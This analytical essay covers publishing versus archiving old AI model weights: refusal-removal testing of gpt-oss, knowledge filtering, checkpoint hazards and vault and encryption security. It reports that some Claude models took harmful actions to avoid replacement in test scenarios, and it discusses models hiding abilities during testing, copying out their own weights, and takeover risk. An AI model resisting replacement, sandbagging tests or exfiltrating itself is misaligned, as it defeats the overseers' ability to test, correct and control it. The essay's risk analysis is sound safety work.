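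Amodei has the better argument about safeguards. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where the person who finds a flaw can fix it and users can install the fix. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but attackers will keep using the old one. The two sides are closer on access than they appear. Taken literally, Amodei's position would allow the publication of any older model that passes the tests, including Anthropic's own.

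### Greenblatt's trade-off

Ryan Greenblatt estimated 100,000 expected deaths a year from open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons, but in the same post he concludes that publishing such models is probably better than keeping them closed. He thinks open weights help reduce a larger danger, that much more powerful AI systems will later escape human control. They let researchers outside the companies retrain a model, study a version that does not refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. They also give the public a clearer view of what AI can do.

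Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, publication would offset a year of bioterrorism deaths if it lowered that toll by just one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure so small an effect, and publication could easily raise the toll instead. As Greenblatt notes, open weights help outsiders make AI more capable, which probably increases the danger.

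The benefit to safety research is uncertain too. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models. The researchers mostly used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt accepted that large open models might not matter, but expected researchers to use bigger ones over time. If the reader is right, publishing an old frontier model would do less for safety than publishing a good small one.

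Greenblatt does not campaign for publication, because many people would die for an uncertain gain. He considers it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may have crossed this threshold, at least unless an impartial and legitimate outside body made the decision. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against publication at this level of danger, since they would use up political influence fighting something that probably helps their cause. He would rather they pressed companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the risks.

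He thinks publication would probably be harmful once models could make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up research into new bioweapons, but leans against publishing those too. He also opposes releases that would reveal important design advances unknown to other leading developers. But he might favour publishing even very capable models if researchers had largely solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

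The first of these conditions may already hold for the newest models. METR's estimates imply that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, although this does not directly measure algorithmic progress. A model from late 2026 could therefore fail Greenblatt's test even when it is a few years old, unless public models have caught up.

Greenblatt adds that open weights would be much less useful if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A sandbox where researchers could retrain a model and study its internal workings would provide much of the research benefit without helping bioterrorists. Sandbox access is a better choice than releasing the weights when an old model has a dangerous skill that no public model has.

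### What companies have done with older models

xAI has gone furthest in publishing its older models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under a licence that allows almost any use. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2, which it had trained and used in 2024. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Grok 2's licence is stricter. Research and non-commercial use are free, but nobody may use the model to train other large AI models.

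A licence like this restrains hardly anyone except companies that fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

When xAI published the weights of Grok 2, Musk promised to release those of Grok 3 in about six months, when that model, which came out in February 2025, would be a year old. Asked again in February 2026 whether xAI would release Grok 3, Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that the weights were still private in late July, a year after the original promise. No later release appears to have followed.

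OpenAI has released new models designed to have open weights instead of releasing its old flagships. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in an early 2025 reply quoted by Willison that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights. That August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

During a livestream on October 28, 2025, a viewer asked whether OpenAI would ever release old models such as the original GPT-4. Altman replied that it might someday release them as "museum artifacts", but that GPT-4 was big and "not that good". He said OpenAI could probably build something better at a tiny scale (OpenAI, 2025). Two released models support his point about size. Grok 2 takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight large graphics chips, according to the instructions in xAI's *Grok 2*. The larger gpt-oss model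 fits on one chip and performs close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from 2025.

Altman's answer does not resolve the question for people who want one particular model. In the same session, he denied any plans to retire GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warmth. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It kept the model available to developers for now and did not mention publishing the weights.

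Users protested. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputes the 0.1% figure on the grounds that free users could not select the model and the service often switched paying users to a newer one. It asks OpenAI to publish the weights under a non-commercial research licence. In another campaign, the #keep4o community is asking for the weights of a text-only version.

OpenAI does not seem to have formally refused these requests, but it has not granted them. According to Daily News' *Will Frontier AI Labs Ever Release Weights of Deprecated Proprietary Models?*, the original GPT-4 was also still private in July 2026. The open letter, which OpenAI signed, dates from the same month. Keeping GPT-4 private is compatible with signing the letter, because a company can support open weights in general without publishing every model it has made.

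Another safety argument against publishing GPT-4o concerns users' mental health. Altman said in the livestream that the model could make things worse for people in a fragile mental state, and that OpenAI therefore moved some conversations to a different model. Published weights would come without that protection. Tests for hacking and virology skills would not detect such harm. A company can avoid it by keeping the old model on its own servers, as Anthropic has done with Claude Opus 3, but users still depend on the company for access.

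### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of how to test a model before publishing it. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether their models refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. OpenAI instead did what an attacker might do with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

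OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. OpenAI then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. It compared the results with those of its closed model o3. For the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 without refusals and also tested three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

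| Tests | gpt-oss after harmful training, compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on the other three | Usually the best, in some cases within the margin of error |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | No better on any | Not compared |

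The biology training helped partly because the model stopped refusing, but the model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made almost no difference. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them, and that many attempts would probably be noticed on a live network.

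OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" threshold in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because OpenAI did not give the competing open-weight models the same harmful training. But a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model than OpenAI did, since it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out.

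An owner could run the same test on an old model. A result from the model's original launch cannot replace a new test, because the new test can use tools and training methods that did not exist then and can compare the model with all the open-weight models published since. The owner should give the best of those models the same harmful training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can also try to make a model safer to publish by keeping dangerous text out of its training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The reduction seems to have made little difference. OpenAI removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology text, and found the two about equally good at biology.

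Stricter filtering worked much better in small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which the University of Oxford (2025) equates to about 25,000 papers. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and lost no unrelated abilities.

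That attack took little compute, however. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a single Nvidia H100 chip could train a model of this size on 300 million tokens in under a day. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford far more training, but might run out of relevant papers first. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information they had not learned in training if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

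Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an alternative. The method adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each kind of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic explains that training on a virology text updates only the virology module, while the general weights stay frozen. Deleting that module afterwards leaves a model close to one that was never trained on the virology texts.

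A company could therefore train one model, offer the complete version to approved biologists, and later publish it without the virology module. AE Studio reports that the removed knowledge stayed out when its researchers simulated an attacker trying to retrain the model, and that the method's advantage grew with model size. The largest model they tested had 5 billion weights, 1/200 as many as a trillion-weight model. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models. The method also doesn't protect against theft of the complete file, which contains every module.

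Both methods work better for biology than for hacking. Virology is largely a body of knowledge that developers can separate from the rest of what a model knows, but much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

Filtering and modular training can't make a finished model safe to publish, because both take place while the model is learning. The owner of an old model would have to train a new one or use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from the existing weights. When AE Studio attacked a leading unlearning method in the same way as its own method, the knowledge returned almost to its original level. A company that hopes to publish a model in 2029 may therefore have to decide before training it which knowledge to leave out or keep separate.

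### A date or a test

A company could promise to publish every model a fixed time after launch, as Musk did for Grok 3. Researchers and users could plan around the date, and everyone would notice if the company missed it. The company would also avoid arguments over benchmarks. A fixed delay protects strategic value reasonably well. A delay of 18 months would be longer than any lag between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

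A fixed release date works much less well against misuse. Publishing all four hypothetical models after 18 months would give terrorists the pathogen model a year and a half before they could download an equally capable one, though 18 months would be long enough for the other three. A 36-month delay would avoid this but would hold back the ordinary model for 28 months longer than necessary. Even 36 months is not safe in general, since an equally capable public model might take longer to appear.

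A capability test adapts to each model. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach, in which a developer may publish a model more openly the better it can demonstrate safety. They also describe its main weakness in 2025, the lack of a common standard, which meant that one company could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published a similar one after little testing. Testing also takes money and skilled staff, and a company that would rather not publish can always find a reason to run another test. It may also have good reasons not to publish that no test of dangerous skills would reveal, such as confidential documents in the training data or newer models that share the old one's weaknesses.

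Deadlines and capability tests work better together. A company could promise to test each model by a fixed date, publish the results, and release the weights only if downloadable models were clearly better at every dangerous task. If the model did not meet that condition, the company would set a date for the next test and could let researchers use the model in a sandbox in the meantime. Under such a promise, xAI would have had to explain its decision publicly in February 2026 if it withheld Grok 3's weights, but it would not have had to release a dangerous model.

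## Protecting archived checkpoints

An old model that a company neither publishes nor deletes may stay in an archive for decades, and even a small yearly chance of theft adds up over that time. The archive may also contain versions that no customer ever used, and some of these are more dangerous than anything the company sells.

### What an archive may contain

Developers usually train a base model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it. They save intermediate checkpoints so that they can restart a failed run or study how an ability developed. Some also make a helpful-only version, for instance to test how much the model could help an attacker. Safety researchers train other models to misbehave, such as by pursuing a hidden goal, and then check whether their methods can detect the misbehavior.

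The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Checkpoint | Strategic value with age | Misuse hazard with age |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Near zero once rivals have an equal | Lasts until attackers can download an equal or defences are ready |
| Base model | Falls at about the same rate, though a rival can apply its own later training to it | Similar to the released model, with few refusals to remove but more work to make it usable |
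| Intermediate checkpoint | Usually lower than the finished model, but a full series could show a rival how training progressed | Usually lower, unless the developer later removed dangerous knowledge |
| Helpful-only version | About the same as the released model | High for as long as the capability is dangerous, because it is ready to use |
| Model never released | Highest when new, and can last if the design is still secret | Depends on why the company held it back |
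| Model trained to misbehave | Usually low | Low for a harmless hidden goal, very high if the training was meant to help attackers |

An intermediate checkpoint can be more dangerous than the finished model. If a company makes a model unlearn virology before release, a checkpoint saved before the unlearning still has that knowledge. The most dangerous research models are versions trained to be as useful to attackers as possible, like the ones OpenAI made when it tested gpt-oss. The developer has little use for such a version after the test and can repeat the training if needed.

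An old helpful-only version can be more dangerous than the company's newest product, even if the product is more capable. Customers of the product have to get past trained refusals, filters and staff who can close their accounts, while a thief with the helpful-only weights faces none of these. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen closed weights pose risks similar to those of open weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

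Suppose the new product would raise an attack's chance of success by 15 percentage points without safeguards, but only 1.5 points with them. An old helpful-only version that adds 10 points gives each attacker almost seven times as much help as the safeguarded product. The total hazard also depends on how many attackers have each model. If 1,000 attackers can use the product, the stolen version is the greater hazard once more than 150 have a copy. If one gang steals it, it might never reach that many attackers, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted model at scale.

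A skilled thief would gain little extra by taking the helpful-only version instead of the released one, because removing refusals takes little training. The difference matters more if the weights reach people who could not do that training themselves.

### Promises to keep old models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less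 likely. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

The case for keeping weights does not depend on model welfare. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who dismisses model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and stores the transcript with the company's analysis. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about retirement were mostly neutral. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users. Anthropic acted on both but does not promise to act on such requests in general.

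The promise does not require Anthropic to keep intermediate checkpoints or research models. It also does not cover helpful-only versions, unless staff use them significantly. Anthropic could therefore delete many of the most hazardous files in its archive without breaking the promise.

Anthropic normally ends public access to a model when it retires it but keeps the weights inside the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and retired on January 5, 2026. Paying users of the Claude website can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, many users and researchers find the model especially compelling. In its retirement interviews, the model expressed interest in sharing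 its reflections, and the company then began publishing weekly essays by it.

Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because serving costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It scheduled the original Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for retirement in mid-June 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists at least six active models that could retire between June and November 2027, so the archive may soon grow quickly. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

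Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's public rules cover only access to its models. It classes a model as "shutdown" when the model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, whether or not OpenAI keeps the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights. OpenAI probably still had GPT-4's weights in October 2025, since Sam Altman then talked about perhaps releasing them as a museum piece, but that is not a promise to keep them. Such a promise matters less for the models Meta and xAI have published, because other people have copies.

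### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts a considerable case for keeping old weights, but he disagrees that companies should keep them to avoid provoking their models. He argues that a company should never have deployed a model that might turn dangerous when threatened with deletion.

Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, also raises a case that Anthropic's announcement does not address. People often discover new abilities in a model months after its release, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model already in use is extremely dangerous because of its ability to make biological weapons, hack or improve itself. The company would have to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them, or the model or another AI might copy them out. Häggström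 thinks this case is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

A company can shut a model down without deleting it. If the company stops every running copy and keeps the weights only on an unplugged drive, the model cannot run or copy itself, although someone could still steal the drive or be tricked into loading the weights. A reader of Häggström's post suggested keeping the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, letting safety researchers study them there, and setting a date for permanent deletion.

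Whether studying an archived model is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose criminals stole the hypothetical pathogen model from the earlier calculation, and nobody published an equally capable one during the ten years needed to build defences. The theft would cause 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 12,000 over the decade. If offline storage had a 0.1% chance of such a theft in its first year, keeping the weights for that year would add 12 expected deaths, equivalent to $120 million at $10 million per death. A year of research might justify that risk if it showed how the danger arose or helped people build defences, but the wishes of former users would not.

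Häggström's argument for deletion therefore holds for a model this dangerous, at least once researchers have had time to study it. The argument is much weaker if an equally dangerous model is already public, because deleting the company's copy would then prevent very little harm.

Anthropic could resolve the conflict by adding an exception to its promise before it needs one, such as allowing deletion if an outside review finds that a theft would be catastrophic and that no public model is as dangerous. Mowshowitz argues that future models will form expectations from how companies treated earlier ones, and advises companies to make only promises they are confident they can keep. Announcing an exception in advance would damage trust less than breaking the promise.

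### Storing a checkpoint step by step

Archiving a model starts with listing every copy. Besides the copies that served customers, there may be backups, compressed versions, and copies on research systems or staff machines. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. Partners may also have copies, and each would have to search its own systems. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft.

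At SL2, RAND (2024) expects a company either to prevent copies that break its rules or to search for them regularly. RAND also lists a central inventory of models in production as a security control. An archive needs the same kind of inventory for models that never reached production. Staff can search for copies using fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. Compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint, so staff also need to look for any unexplained file large enough to contain weights.

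The company then decides how many copies to keep. If each drive has a 5% chance of failing before the next check, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three of three copies is about one in 8,000. But each copy is another target for thieves, so two or three copies in separate vaults are a reasonable compromise. Each vault also needs the software and instructions for running the model, because future engineers may not be able to use the weights without them.

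Staff can write the weights to encrypted drives and carry the drives to the vaults, which keeps the weights off any network that outsiders can reach. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues already requires encrypted physical media for large transfers out of its most protected areas.

Anyone with the encryption key can read the drives, so the key needs as much protection as the weights. At SL5, RAND allows no way to recover a lost key. This stops a thief from abusing a recovery system, but losing the key would make a model that the company had promised to keep permanently unreadable. A standard mathematical method reduces the risks of both theft and loss by splitting the key into five shares, so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing about it.

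Suppose each of five people has a 5% chance of losing their share over ten years.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Shares a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the whole key | 5% | 1 |
| Any three of five shares rebuild it | 0.12% | 3 |
| All five shares are necessary | 23% | 5 |

If a thief also had a 5% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least three would be 0.12%. These figures assume that the losses and thefts are independent, which they would not be if all five people kept their shares in the same office safe.

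Opening the archive should also require more than one person. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people for operations on the weights, including at least one with the highest clearance, and recommends enforcing this through divided keys or approval software. Even at SL3, RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy of the full weights, and for no more than 20 people to be able to make copies. Far fewer people need that ability for an archive that staff open once a year.

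At least once a year, staff should count the drives, inspect their seals, recompute the fingerprints and replace ageing hardware. Reading a full 20-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, so the work is slow but cheap. Staff should also confirm that all key holders still have their shares. When a holder leaves, the company should re-encrypt the weights with a new key, since the old shares still open the old copies. RAND suggests planting fake weights on a server that nobody has reason to use, so that any access raises an alarm. Many experts doubt that these decoys work.

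When protection is no longer worthwhile and the company does not want to publish the model, it can delete it. If the decryption key is split into five shares and any three can reconstruct it, destroying three makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including copies the company has forgotten. This does not work for unencrypted copies, or if someone has secretly duplicated the shares. Staff should also destroy the drives in front of witnesses and get written confirmation from every partner on the list. Under the EU's code, secure deletion ends the duty to protect a model, so the company has a legal reason to keep records of the deletion. An outside inspector can confirm that the company destroyed every drive on its list, but not that the list was complete.

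### Stolen copies that thieves can read later

A thief who takes an encrypted copy today can store it until someone can break the encryption. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Collecting the data takes no codebreaking skill, only network access and storage, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). A two-terabyte model fits on one ordinary hard drive. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) finds that storage costs are trivial, so the main defence is to make decryption expensive.

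The most likely way to break the encryption is with a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* (2026) describes the US standards agency's new standards, which are meant to prepare for one. The methods most at risk are those that two computers use to agree on a secret key over a network, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the key from recorded traffic and then read everything that key protected.

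The encryption on the drive itself is much harder to break. The best known quantum search would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, which is far beyond any foreseeable machine. It would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key, the minimum that RAND asks for at SL1. An archive should therefore use 256-bit keys, which RAND requires from SL2 upwards.

Post-quantum encryption replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods that no known quantum algorithm can break. It protects only what a company sends after switching. If a thief recorded a transfer in 2026, re-encrypting the archive in 2027 would not affect the thief's copy. Until a company switches, changing keys often during a transfer helps, as Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out. If the company used a new key exchange for every gigabyte, a thief would have to break about 2,000 exchanges instead of one to read a two-terabyte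 model. Carrying the drives and key shares by hand leaves no network traffic to record.

New mathematics could also break encryption without a quantum computer. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a proposed post-quantum method, with an ordinary computer. Post-quantum methods are newer than RSA and have had less testing. Combining a new method with an old one is therefore safer, because a thief would have to break both.

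For most models, later decryption is less serious than for diplomatic secrets. Someone who copies an encrypted file in 2026 and decrypts it in 2036 gets a ten-year-old model, which will almost certainly have no strategic value left. The model would still be dangerous if it helped people make pathogens and nobody had released an equally capable model or built defences. Confidential documents that it had memorised could also still be sensitive. A company should switch to post-quantum encryption first for models that carry either risk.

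### Why an archive is cheaper to secure

An archived checkpoint has no users, so it is easier to isolate than a model in service. A model in service has to answer customers over the internet at any hour, usually from many machines, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it. At SL5, RAND expects models in service to need specialised hardware that did not exist in 2024, whereas other copies can stay on a network with no outside connection. Even that network may let out up to 50 gigabytes of data a month, while an archive can normally let out nothing.

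Isolating an archive also does little to slow research, whereas slower research accounts for much of the cost of protecting newer models. A vault still needs guards, vetted staff and trustworthy equipment, but several models can share them. Suppose a state-proof vault costs $1 million a month and holds 20 models, so that protecting each one costs $50,000 a month. The earlier calculation put the cost of state-proof security at $20 million a month. At that cost, it was worthwhile for the pathogen model for less than four months if a state's stolen copy had a 0.1% chance of becoming public. At $50,000 a month, it would be worthwhile until about a week before an equal model became public, at 36 months.

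Archiving makes a model easier to protect only after its last copy leaves service. Because Anthropic still offers access to Claude Opus 3, it has to keep a copy on machines that customers can reach, so locking another copy in a vault would add little protection against theft. The added risk from keeping this model in service is small, because it is old enough to have lost its strategic value and predates the models for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help with biological weapons. Keeping Claude Opus 4, the first of those models, in service would be a harder decision, because its theft could still be dangerous if no public model gives as much help.

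A company could also bring an archived model back for short periods. If researchers used it on an isolated system for four weeks a year, it would spend 92% less time outside the vault than a model that was always available. Mowshowitz explains that permanent access is expensive because engineers have to keep each old model compatible with current systems, and the company has to keep machines ready or start them on request. Slower access with more conditions would cost less and serve researchers well enough, but it wouldn't suit people who want to talk to a favourite model every day.

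### If the company fails or is sold

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. In a bankruptcy, creditors could want to sell its weights, and the staff who know where the copies are may already have left. A buyer might keep the archive but cut its security budget, and a public announcement may not legally bind the buyer.

Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over any weights still too dangerous to release and protect them until they are safe to publish. This would extend protection without committing anyone to guard every model forever. Mowshowitz does not name a successor, and each candidate has drawbacks. Another AI company would have the skills but would gain a competitor's secrets. A university or charity would have less reason to exploit the weights but probably could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. A government laboratory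 could keep one out, but the government might use the models for its own cyberattacks.

Dividing the key would make a successor easier to trust. A government laboratory could store the drives while a university, a court-appointed trustee and three former employees each held one share of the key. If opening the archive required any three shares, the laboratory could not open it alone, nor could the university and the trustee together. But the three former employees could, so the company might give one of their shares to another institution.

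The successor would also need an endowment of about $400 million to guard the vault forever at $12 million a year, assuming the investments earned 3% above inflation. A laboratory that already guards military secrets could guard a few drives as well for much less.

A company should make these arrangements while it is financially healthy, since it may have neither the time nor the money once it is failing. It could sign a contract that takes effect if it goes bankrupt or is sold to a buyer that does not meet agreed security standards. The contract should state what happens if no suitable successor is available. The company could publish models that public models clearly outperform at every dangerous task, and delete the most dangerous of the rest before it can no longer pay to protect them.
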